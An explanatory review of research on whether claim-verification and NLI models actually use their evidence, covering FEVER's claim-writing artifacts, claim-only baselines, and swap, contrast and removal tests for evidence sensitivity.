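# Whether Claim-Verification Models Use or Ignore Their Evidence, and What Contrastive Training Changes

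## What claim verification is and how verifiers are trained

Claim verification, also known as fact verification, is the task of deciding whether a piece of text supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it unsettled. A model that performs this task is called a verifier. The task began as an aid to journalists and is now also used to check the output of language models. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying the Verifiers* that developers use verifiers to score the factual accuracy of language models and to supply the reward signal when training models to be more accurate.

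In formal terms a verifier is a function with two inputs. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, write it as

f : C × S → {SUP, REF, NEI}

where C is the set of short factual statements, S is the set of sentences in a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and the three outputs are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information" (NEI).

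A verifier needs the evidence as well as the claim because evidence can change. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep has never won Wimbledon. Her Wikipedia page supported that claim until she won the title in July 2019, and the updated page refutes it. If the evidence were a sentence giving only her place of birth, the correct label would be NEI (not enough info). The claim is the same in all three cases, so no function of the claim alone can label all three correctly.

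The verdict describes how the evidence bears on the claim, which may differ from whether the claim is true. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) told annotators of *FEVER*, the most widely used dataset in the field, that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships. The right label is NEI (not enough information), regardless of what the annotator knows about Shakira. Some later work, such as that of Seo and colleagues, merges "refutes" and NEI into a single "not attributable" label, but the three-way version is the usual one.

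A complete fact-checking system must also find evidence before it can judge a claim. The question of whether a verifier uses its evidence is about the judging step, when the verifier already has the text.

### How FEVER was written

People wrote all 185,445 claims in FEVER specifically for the dataset. Thorne and colleagues describe a trained team of 50 native speakers of US English, half of whom only wrote claims, though later papers tend to call the claim writers crowd workers.

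Each writer received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page, along with the opening sentences of the pages it linked to, and wrote claims that each stated a single fact about the page's subject. The writer then altered each claim in up to six ways. The guidelines illustrate them with the claim that Barack Obama toured the UK:

| Alteration | Resulting claim |
|---|---|
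| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

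In trials, most writers struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to highlight that word and discourage its use.

In a separate stage, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence labelled each claim. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that supported or refuted the claim, called the gold evidence. NEI claims have no gold evidence, so anyone who trains a verifier on FEVER has to use some other text in its place. The training portion has more supported claims (80,035) than refuted (29,775) or NEI (35,639) ones, while the development and test portions have equal numbers of each, so guessing scores about 33% on them.

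The FEVER abstract reports that the baseline system reached 31.87% accuracy, or 50.91% "if we ignore the evidence". For the higher figure, a verdict counts as correct even when the system retrieved different sentences from the ones the annotators had marked. The system had evidence in both cases, so the higher figure does not measure how well a model does from the claim alone.

Two other datasets recur in this literature. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, which has 1,409 claims. Experts and science students wrote them from citation sentences in research papers, to be checked against the abstracts of the cited work. VitaminC (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) has more than 400,000 claim-evidence pairs, designed so that the same claim appears with two nearly identical evidence texts that require different verdicts.

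### Fine-tuning and what it rewards

Most verifiers in these studies began as general language models. The standard example is BERT, a network from Google with 110 million parameters in its smaller version and 340 million in its larger one. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, largely by hiding 15% of the word pieces and having the network predict them. Pretraining needs no labels. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, which for BERT takes at most a few hours on a single graphics processor.

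To fine-tune a verifier, a developer joins claim and evidence into one sequence with a separator between them. The network condenses the sequence into a vector h. A newly added layer of weights W turns h into three scores, and the softmax function turns those into probabilities that sum to one:

p(y | c, e) = softmax(W h)

Here c is the claim, e is the evidence and y is a verdict. If y* is the annotators' label for an example, the loss on that example is −log p(y* | c, e). Training adjusts W and all of BERT's original weights to reduce the loss across the dataset.

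This formula takes the evidence as an input but has no term that measures whether the model uses it. Suppose nine in ten claims with the word "never" are labeled "refutes". A model that predicts "refutes" for every such claim gets nine in ten of them right without using the evidence, and its loss falls just as it would if the model compared the claim with the evidence. Accuracy doesn't measure use of the evidence either, since it is only the share of verdicts that match the labels. If the test claims come from the same writers as the training claims, the rule about "never" works on them too.

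A rule of this kind is called a shortcut because it predicts a dataset's labels without doing the task the dataset was meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes in the original data, so only pictures that broke the link between position and label could show which one the network relied on.

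A developer can also get a verifier without fine-tuning, by giving a large language model the claim and the evidence in a prompt and asking for a verdict, with or without worked examples. Seo and colleagues compared twelve such models with MiniCheck, a fine-tuned verifier with 7 billion parameters. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved all but one of the large models, and OpenAI's o1 with those examples performed best. MiniCheck was well behind on claims that require several steps of reasoning. Seo and colleagues still want small verifiers, because calling a large model for every reward in a training run is impractical.

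The other argument for fine-tuning a small model is price. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on 1,008 examples from HealthVer, a dataset of health claims, for about 35 cents. It reached a macro-F1 of 65.2, against 53.2 for GPT-4o and 42.4 for GPT-5, and cost about 3 cents per thousand verdicts, compared with $1.30 for GPT-4o. But Kumar gave the two OpenAI models no worked examples and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the gap is a poor guide to how well large models perform when prompted carefully.

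Fine-tuned and prompted verifiers may ignore evidence for different reasons. A fine-tuned classifier has seen thousands of labels from one dataset and can learn whatever quirks the dataset's writers left in it. A prompted model has had no such training, but it can fall back on memorised knowledge. Given the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol" and no evidence, GPT-4o answered "refutes". The claim is false, but the correct verdict was NEI (not enough information) because the model had no evidence to judge it by. The fine-tuned Mistral model answered NEI, and Kumar credits fine-tuning with teaching models to attend to evidence. The example only weakly supports this explanation, since every NEI claim in the SciFact data that Kumar used for training had an empty evidence field, and a model could learn to answer NEI whenever the field is blank.

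### The precedent in natural language inference

Researchers had reason to suspect shortcuts in claim verification before anyone looked for them, because a similar task, natural language inference (NLI), had just turned out to have many. An NLI model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Claim verification has nearly the same form, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

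In 2018 three groups independently trained models on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 550,000 pairs, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reached 67.0% with a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) reached 63.3% using single words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reached 69.0% with a neural network and also tested nine other datasets. The network beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets but gained nothing on the other four, so the weakness comes from particular datasets rather than from the task itself.

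The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the sentences. For SNLI, workers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock, a worker wrote that there were at least three people on the dock (true), that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family (possible) and that she was not taking money for them (false). Gururangan and colleagues found these patterns across the dataset. Vague numbers were associated with entailment, added purposes with the neutral label, and words such as "nobody" and "never" with contradiction. The word "cat" was also associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

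Poliak and colleagues add a distinction that also applies to claims. A model that doesn't see the premise may succeed because it has picked up such habits, or because it knows something about the world. For example, one hypothesis in their collection states that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, which a well-informed reader would believe without a premise. They regard success from world knowledge as more defensible, though still outside the spirit of the task.

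A high score from the hypothesis alone proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. Two of the 2018 studies tested whether such models do. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Tsuchiya took two trained models and replaced every word of the premises with a symbol for "unknown word". One model's accuracy dropped from 76.8% to 54.1%, and the other's from 81.4% to 48.6%. Both results suggest that the models relied partly on the shortcut. Tsuchiya's models lost a lot of accuracy without the premise, so they had been using it, but they still scored far above the third or so expected from guessing.

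The hypothesis-only model has since become a routine check. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still starts with one, which uses the same softmax and loss as an ordinary classifier but doesn't receive the premise. FEVER was an obvious candidate for the same check because its writers also produced sentences on instruction, and the instructions often determined in advance whether a sentence would be true.

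### Where the question comes from

By the mid-2020s, this suspicion had become a common remark. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024, revised 2025) examines how language models use text retrieved by a search. Its review of earlier work states that language models fine-tuned for claim verification "have been shown to ignore evidence", citing the 2019 paper on FEVER and the 2021 paper that introduced VitaminC.

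*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes the same findings more narrowly. It reports that claim-only classifiers can partially solve FEVER, and that adversarial or contrastive data show that ordinary accuracy can hide brittle decision rules. These findings concern a dataset and a metric, while the broader remark is about trained models, without specifying what they were trained on.

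Omitting the training data matters because the two cited studies used different data. In 2019 Schuster and colleagues trained their models on FEVER. In 2021 Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay trained some models on FEVER alone and others on FEVER plus VitaminC, which they had built so that a verifier would have to consult its evidence. Contrastive data may be a remedy if only the models trained on FEVER alone ignored their evidence, but it failed if the models trained with VitaminC ignored theirs too.

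## What it means to ignore evidence, and how to test for it

The statement that a verifier ignores its evidence can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

The weakest version of the charge that a verifier ignores evidence is about its dataset. A dataset is exploitable if some function of the claim alone predicts the labels much better than always giving the most common label. A verifier trained on such a dataset could score well without using the evidence.

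The literal version is about the verifier. A verifier f is unresponsive on a claim c if its verdict stays the same whatever the evidence:

f(c, e) = f(c, e′) for any two evidence texts e and e′

A verifier may be unresponsive to evidence on some claims but not others, so it is useful to measure the share of claims on which it is unresponsive.

A verifier can also be superficial, meaning that its verdict depends on a surface property of the evidence rather than on its meaning. That property might be how many words the evidence shares with the claim, or whether there is any evidence at all. *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (2018) tested five NLI models on hypotheses that repeat a run of words from the premise but don't follow from it. For example, "The judge who met the lawyer resigned" contains the words "the lawyer resigned", but the person who resigned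 was the judge. Guessing would score 50% on this test, and the models scored close to 0%. They used the premise mostly to check whether it contained the words of the hypothesis.

Current language models sometimes make a similar mistake. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a 9-billion-parameter model the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, along with only passages written for other claims. One passage traced an unrelated statement to a prank website called React 365. Two copies quoted this passage as refuting the claim, although the two had only the number in common, and a third copy, assigned to check quotations, accepted it. When a single copy judged the claim from the same passages, it correctly declined to decide.

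### From a claim-only score to a model that ignores evidence

The usual argument starts from an exploitable dataset and concludes that the verifier is unresponsive. Written out, it has five steps:

1. A claim-only classifier scores well above chance. On FEVER, Schuster, Shah and colleagues measured 61.7%, where guessing gives about 33%.
2. So the claims contain cues that predict the labels.
3. The full verifier trained on the same claims, with a loss that rewards any cue that predicts the label.
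4. So the full verifier learned those cues.
5. So the full verifier decides by the cues and ignores the evidence.

Step 2 is safe when the classifier is a small model that learned from the dataset's own labels. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses claim-only classifiers this way, to check the dataset. The step is less safe for large language models, which can succeed on part of an input by other means. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve language models on multiple-choice questions, showing them only the answer options. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning often included a guess at the missing question. When a model guessed a question and then picked the right option, the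 guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked the wrong one. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but these results make it hard to attribute the whole score to quirks of wording.

Step 3 is true of ordinary fine-tuning. Step 4 is plausible but doesn't follow, because the claim-only classifier is a different model from the full verifier and had only the claims to learn from. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to training a person on examples that contain giveaways. A person who sees the examples without the relevant context has to rely on the giveaways, but one who sees the full examples may still learn to do the task properly. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI data and models, overlooks this difference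 when it says that an above-chance score on partial input "suggests that models learn to exploit" the correlations in the data.

Models sometimes rely on accidental cues in their input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied a task in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's run and names the step that caused it to fail. In 310 of 311 logs from one agent system, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step because of how the benchmark's designers had inserted the errors. Models fine-tuned on these logs found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao then filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps, leaving the error where it was. The fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without fine-tuning, which had scored under 60% to begin with, lost at most 9. Both groups had been given the same cue, so its presence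 alone could not have shown which models relied on it.

Another problem with step 5 is that a verifier can learn a cue and still use the evidence. A completely unresponsive verifier's output depends only on the claim, so it can't be more accurate than the best possible claim-only classifier. In Srikanth and Rudinger's experiments, a model trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 70%, and one trained on premises and hypotheses scored 91%. The full model therefore got at least 21 in every 100 examples right that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which would be hard to explain if it ignored the premise. The other 70 or so are ambiguous, because the cue and the premise point to the same answer. To find out which one the model used, a researcher has to test it on examples where they point to different answers.

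### Editing the evidence by hand

Srikanth and Rudinger did this by rewriting premises. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT with 125 million parameters, on ordinary data. They picked test examples that either a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, because these were likely to contain cues. They kept each hypothesis and changed the premise so that a different label became correct. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise places her in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara.

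One author wrote the edits and another labelled them without seeing the intended label, with substantial agreement. The set has 600 examples. Half come from SNLI, with 50 for each possible change of label. The model's accuracy on the edited SNLI examples was:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
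| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The other 300 examples come from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Accuracy on these was 75% in one direction and 76% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The word-counting model scored only 16% on the edited SNLI examples and 24.3% on the rest, so the edits hadn't simply introduced new giveaway words.

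A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old verdict and failed nearly all of these. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input scores are "agnostic warning signs" because they show that a full model might be ignoring context, but not that it is.

This conclusion gives too little attention to the 42%. RoBERTa got only 21 of 50 examples right when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, and in most of its errors it kept answering "neutral". The equivalent in claim verification is a claim that lacked decisive evidence until a new source confirmed it, which is common in fact-checking. The average over the six kinds of edit is about 73%, well below the model's 91% on the original test set, and the reported figures are the best of five training runs. Some of the drop may have occurred because the edited premises were unlike the photo captions the model had trained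 on. Still, the experiment refutes the claim that such models never use the premise, though a cue may outweigh the premise in a sizeable minority of cases.

### Swapping the evidence at random

Hand-written edits are slow to make, which limits them to a few hundred examples. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea as the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test. In terms of claim verification, it works as follows:

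1. Run the verifier on every example and keep those where it answered "supports" or "refutes".
2. Replace the evidence with that of another example, drawn at random from the same dataset. The new text almost certainly has nothing to do with the claim, so the right verdict is now NEI.
3. Record whether the verdict changed.
4. Repeat with five random replacements per example and average.

The score, called attentiveness, is the share of verdicts that changed:

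attentiveness = P( f(c, e′) ≠ f(c, e) | f(c, e) ≠ NEI )

The test excludes examples that the verifier labeled NEI before the swap. NEI is also the correct label after the swap, so an unchanged verdict would not show whether the verifier ignored the evidence.

Elazar and colleagues reject the simpler test of deleting the evidence and checking whether the verdict stays the same, because the model has never seen an example with half the input missing and its answer might be a reaction to the strange format. The same objection applies to Tsuchiya's test with "unknown word" symbols. When the evidence is swapped for another text, the input at least looks normal.

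The swap relies on a claim being unrelated to randomly chosen evidence. The researchers checked 50 swapped pairs by hand for each of ten datasets and found that the old label no longer applied in 92% to 100% of them. They dropped SNLI, where "neutral" was right for only 70% of the swapped pairs. Many SNLI captions describe a man or a woman doing something, so a random caption often seems to contradict the hypothesis.

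The datasets covered four tasks, including NLI, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension. Some results for fine-tuned models are below. The partial-input column gives the best score from any model trained on only one part of the input.

| Dataset | Task | Always the most common answer | Best partial-input score | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | NLI | 52.7 | 63.2 | 97.0–100 |
| WANLI | NLI | 48.3 | 55.7 | 97.8–99.8 |
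| MNLI | NLI | 35.4 | 61.7 | 46.9–81.8 |
| QQP | Paraphrase | 63.2 | 78.8 | 97.1–99.9 |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | 55.8 | 58.6 | 78.7–100 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | 33.4 | 98.5 | 97.6–99.5 |

MNLI fits the usual argument, because many of its labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, and models trained on it often gave the same label after the premise changed. The lowest attentiveness score, 46.9, came from a model that had barely learned the task, but the others, with accuracies between 83% and 91%, scored only 64 to 82. SQuAD 2.0 goes against the argument. A model could answer almost every question without the real passage, yet the full models nearly always changed their answer when the passage changed. That partial-input score is inflated, however, because the question-only models received an unrelated passage with the correct answer inserted. QQP is a cleaner counterexample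 because partial-input models scored more than 15 points above the most-common-label baseline, yet attentiveness was 97 or higher.

Reliance on cues therefore varied with the dataset and with how the model learned the task. Elazar and colleagues tested Flan-T5-large, which had already trained on 1,836 tasks with written instructions. With only a prompt, its attentiveness on MNLI was 94.8 and its accuracy 86.8%. After fine-tuning on MNLI, its accuracy rose to 90.4%, but its attentiveness fell to 77.1.

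Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect on GPT-3. Without any, it scored 53.7% on MNLI with an attentiveness of 92.9. With nine examples, three for each label, its accuracy rose to 77.4% but its attentiveness fell to 62.0, a drop that measuring accuracy alone would have missed. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MNLI's labels during pretraining. That could explain a low attentiveness score, but not why it was high before the examples were added. On RTE and PAWS, attentiveness stayed at 99 or above with or without examples.

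Elazar and colleagues present their results as more mixed than Srikanth and Rudinger's, but the two groups got similar numbers for the one model they both tested. RoBERTa-base gave the right new label on about 73% of the edited SNLI examples and changed 73.4% of its verdicts on MNLI. The match is partly luck, because the datasets and tests differ. The groups disagree mostly about whether to emphasise the three-quarters of cases where the model used the premise or the quarter where it may not have.

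The swap test has a serious weakness, which its designers acknowledge. Two random texts rarely share many words, so a model that answers "entailment" when the words overlap and "neutral" when they don't would get a nearly perfect score.

One attempted remedy was to add randomly swapped pairs, labelled "neutral", to the training data. This raised T5-large's attentiveness on MNLI from 71.5 to 99.7 and left its accuracy unchanged at 89.3%. The model may have learned to compare the two sentences, or only that sentences on different topics are neutral, which is all the swapped pairs require. For GPT-3, adding swapped pairs to the prompt raised attentiveness by about ten points but lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 66.4%.

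### Why a weak claim-only score does not clear a dataset

A low claim-only score, like a high one, proves less than it seems to. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two versions of SNLI to show this. For the first, they made three copies of each example, one per label, and replaced each copy's premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model receives the same sentence with three different labels, so it can do no better than chance. A model that receives both parts can score 100% by copying the label from the premise, without doing any inference.

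A premise-only model would catch that trick, so the second version hides the label in two halves. It adds one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the combination determines the label:

| Label | Code word in premise + code word in hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | A+B, C+D, E+F |
| Contradiction | A+F, C+B, E+D |
| Neutral | A+D, C+F, E+B |

Each code word appears once with every label, so neither half is any use alone. Together they settle the label every time.

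These datasets are artificial, but Feng and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in the real SNLI. Their BERT model scored 70.10% from hypotheses alone and 88.28% from full input. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". The word doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but children near cameras tend to be smiling in SNLI's training data, so "contradiction" was a likely label.

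PAWS, in the table above, may be another case. RoBERTa-large learned nothing from one sentence alone, scoring 55.8%, the same as always giving the most common label. Yet with both sentences its attentiveness was only 78.7, so it still called about a fifth of the random pairs paraphrases. The sentences in a PAWS pair share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing, so a model trained on PAWS never sees two unrelated sentences and may behave erratically on them. A swap can therefore create unfamiliar input too, although less obviously than a deletion does.

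When claim-verification data pairs each claim with both supporting and refuting evidence, as in the VitaminC pairs, a model can't predict the label from the claim alone, but it can still rely on patterns that involve the claim and the evidence together.

### Removing the evidence

Another approach is to remove the text that settles the claim and check whether the verifier returns NEI, which is then the correct verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues ran a version of this test on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. They replaced the annotated evidence with passages on similar topics written for other claims, which avoids giving the verifier a blank input.

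A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters gave a definite verdict on 203 claims when the annotated evidence was available, and on 43 when other passages replaced it. For a version with 27 billion parameters, the count fell from 146 to 21. Both models depended on the evidence for most of their verdicts. The remaining verdicts were better than guesses, since 27 of the smaller model's 43 and 17 of the larger model's 21 agreed with the fact-checkers. The models may have remembered the answers, or some of the replacement passages may have been relevant. This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

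The larger model's lower count doesn't clearly show that it used the passages better. It also answered NEI more often when the evidence was good, including on 59 of the 105 claims that the evidence supported. A verifier that always answers NEI would pass any removal test, so the result is informative only alongside accuracy on intact evidence.

The amount of evidence removed also matters. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) cut small pieces out of evidence sentences. Three fine-tuned models detected a missing date 63% of the time but a missing adverbial phrase only 21% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removes evidence over several rounds.

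To separate memory from other causes, a researcher needs to know which hypotheses the model already judges true. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked three large language models whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown before using it in an NLI test. They replaced the verb phrase of the premise with a random one but kept the names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail that he is a politician from Texas. The models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had already judged the hypothesis true (1.9 times as often for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). Keeping the names also avoids the sudden loss of shared words that makes a swap to random evidence so easy to detect.

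### Two verifiers with the same accuracy

An invented example shows how the tests differ. Suppose the wording of the claims in a dataset predicts 80% of the labels. One verifier, the claim reader, uses only that wording and is right 80% of the time. Another, the evidence reader, compares the claim with the evidence but misjudges one in five texts on the claim's topic, so it is also right 80% of the time. The two would rank equally on a leaderboard. With unrelated texts, the evidence reader misjudges only one in twenty.

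Now take 100 claims that the evidence supports. To keep the counting simple, suppose that when either verifier makes a mistake on evidence that settles a claim, it gives the opposite verdict rather than NEI.

In a **claim-only test**, a researcher trains a new classifier on the claims alone. If it reaches 80% accuracy, that score describes the dataset and would be the same whichever verifier the researcher meant to investigate.

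The swap test gives each claim random evidence from elsewhere. The claim reader changes none of its 100 verdicts. The evidence reader changes 95 of its 100 to "not enough information" (NEI).

**Contrast test.** Each claim gets a second evidence text, nearly identical to the first, that refutes it. The claim reader gives the same verdict both times, so it is right on exactly one text in every pair. Its accuracy over the 200 texts is 50%, but its pair accuracy (the share of pairs with both verdicts right) is 0%. The evidence reader is right on 80% of the first texts and 80% of the second. If its mistakes on the two texts are independent, it gets both right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Its verdict changes in both cases, so its flip rate is 68%. This includes the pairs where both verdicts are wrong and change from "refutes" to "supports", so a flip shows that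 the verifier responded to the evidence but not that it responded correctly.

In the **removal test**, the researcher deletes the sentences that settle each claim and leaves the rest of the page. The evidence reader then changes its verdict to NEI (not enough information) for 80 of the 100 claims, while the claim reader never does.

| | Claim reader | Evidence reader |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 80% | 80% |
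| New claim-only classifier on this dataset | 80% | 80% |
| Verdict changes after random swap | 0% | 95% |
| Flip rate on contrastive pairs | 0% | 68% |
| Pair accuracy | 0% | 64% |
| Answers NEI after removal | 0% | 80% |

The swap, contrast and removal tests all separate these two verifiers, but the swap and removal tests can miss a superficial one. Suppose a verifier answers "supports" when the evidence contains most of the words in the claim, and NEI otherwise. After a random swap the shared words are gone, so it answers NEI for all 100 claims and scores better than the evidence reader. It also does well on removal if the deleted sentences were the ones that shared words with the claim. But if a contrastive pair differs only in a date or a number, most of the words still match, and the verifier answers "supports" both times. Its pair accuracy is then 0%, the same as the claim reader's.

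### Which test exposes which behaviour

The contrast test is the most demanding of the four because it changes the meaning of the evidence while keeping most other things the same. However, it doesn't show why a verifier fails. A verifier that keeps answering "supports" may be following the wording of the claim, counting shared words or relying on memory. Distinguishing these causes requires another comparison, such as McKenna and colleagues' split between statements the model already treats as true and statements it doesn't.

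A verifier may also predict NEI when the evidence field is blank and otherwise predict a label from the claim alone. A removal test catches this only if some text stays in the field, because the verifier then keeps relying on the claim and fails. If the researcher deletes everything, the verifier predicts NEI and passes.

| Test | Cues in the claim | Word overlap | Presence of evidence | Memorised knowledge |
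|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-only classifier | Shows that the dataset contains them, not that a verifier uses them | No | No | Only if the classifier is itself a large language model, and then mixed with cues |
| Random swap | Yes | No: the overlap disappears, so the verdict changes for the wrong reason | Yes: text is still there, so the verdict stays | Yes, but looks the same as a claim cue |
| Contrastive pair | Yes | Yes, if both texts share about equally many words with the claim | Yes | Yes, when one text conflicts with what the model remembers |
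| Evidence removal | Yes | Only if the remaining text still shares words with the claim | Only if some text remains | Yes, but looks the same as a claim cue |

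## How claims give away their labels

In 2019 Schuster and colleagues ran the claim-only test on FEVER. They fine-tuned BERT on the training claims without the evidence and scored it on the development set, because the test labels are hidden. BERT judged 61.7% of claims correctly, where always giving the same verdict would score 33.3%. NSMN, the system that won the 2018 FEVER competition, scored only 8 points higher with evidence, at 69.7%. BERT also beat a network from the original FEVER baseline, which scored 52.1% with evidence.

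As with an NLI hypothesis, a model can predict a claim's label without evidence, using either the claim's wording or facts learned in pretraining. Schuster and colleagues gave an example of each in their conference talk. "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" contains a telltale phrase. BERT also correctly labelled "Trevor Griffiths was born on April 4, 1935" from the claim alone, although it contains no such phrase. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims.

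### Phrases that predict the verdict

To find the telltale phrases, Schuster and colleagues ranked the bigrams (two-word phrases) in the training claims by a statistic called local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here w is a phrase and l is a label. p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that fall in claims with that label, and p(l) is the label's share overall. The logarithm is positive when the label is more common with the phrase than overall. p(w, l) is the share of all bigrams in the dataset that are this phrase in a claim with this label, and it gives common phrases more weight. Without it, a phrase that occurred once, in a refuted claim, would rank at the top of the list.

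Take "did not" and the label "refutes". In training, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims. Refuted claims make up 29,775 of the 145,449 training claims, or about 20.5%, so the phrase makes the label four times as likely as usual, and log(0.83 / 0.205) ≈ 1.40. The published LMI is 0.001478, which implies p(w, l) ≈ 0.00106. In other words, about one in every 950 bigrams in the training claims is a "did not" in a refuted claim. Multiplying the two factors gives the LMI back:

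0.00106 × 1.40 ≈ 0.00148

That is the highest value of any bigram for "refutes". "To be" is so common that it also makes the top ten, although only half of its occurrences are in refuted claims.

The table shows how often some of the top-ranked phrases occur with their label. For comparison, 55% of training claims are supported, 20% refuted and 25% NEI (not enough information), while the development set is split equally among the three labels.

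| Phrase | Label | Training | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | Refutes | 83% | 90% |
| failed to | Refutes | 88% | 96% |
| unable to | Refutes | 88% | 95% |
| least one | Supports | 90% | 77% |
| person who | Supports | 90% | 61% |
| worked with | NEI | 40% | 56% |
| wyatt earp | NEI | 42% | Does not occur |

The way people wrote the claims explains most of this. Writers started from true sentences in Wikipedia, so negating one usually made a false claim. They rarely started from a false statement that a "not" would make true. Thorne and colleagues had tried to discourage the use of "not", but six of the ten top phrases for "refutes" are negative or restrictive without it, including "yet to", "refused to" and "only ever". Their redesign seems to have spread the cue over more phrases rather than removing it. The cues for "supports" probably have a similar origin, since "at least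 one" and "a person who" are natural ways to make a claim more general while keeping it true.

NEI claims have weaker cues, and some of the top phrases for that label are just names. Names don't help on new claims, because Thorne and colleagues put all the claims written from a given Wikipedia page in the same part of the dataset. Habits of wording do carry over, because writers repeat them across subjects.

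Schuster and colleagues estimate that the top 1,000 bigrams for each label could reveal the labels of 34.3% of refuted claims in the development set, 32.8% of supported ones and 16.2% of NEI ones. A classifier that labeled all of these correctly and guessed the rest would score about 52%. The other 10 points of BERT's accuracy must come from weaker patterns of wording or from knowledge.

### Wording or knowledge

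BERT's results can't show which of the two it used, so Schuster and colleagues turned to InferSent, an older network that starts with a list of numbers (an embedding) for each word. They trained one copy with GloVe embeddings, which are based on how often words appear near each other in a large body of text and so carry some knowledge of the world. The other copy started with random embeddings and could learn only from the FEVER claims. The GloVe version scored 57.3% and the random version 54.1%.

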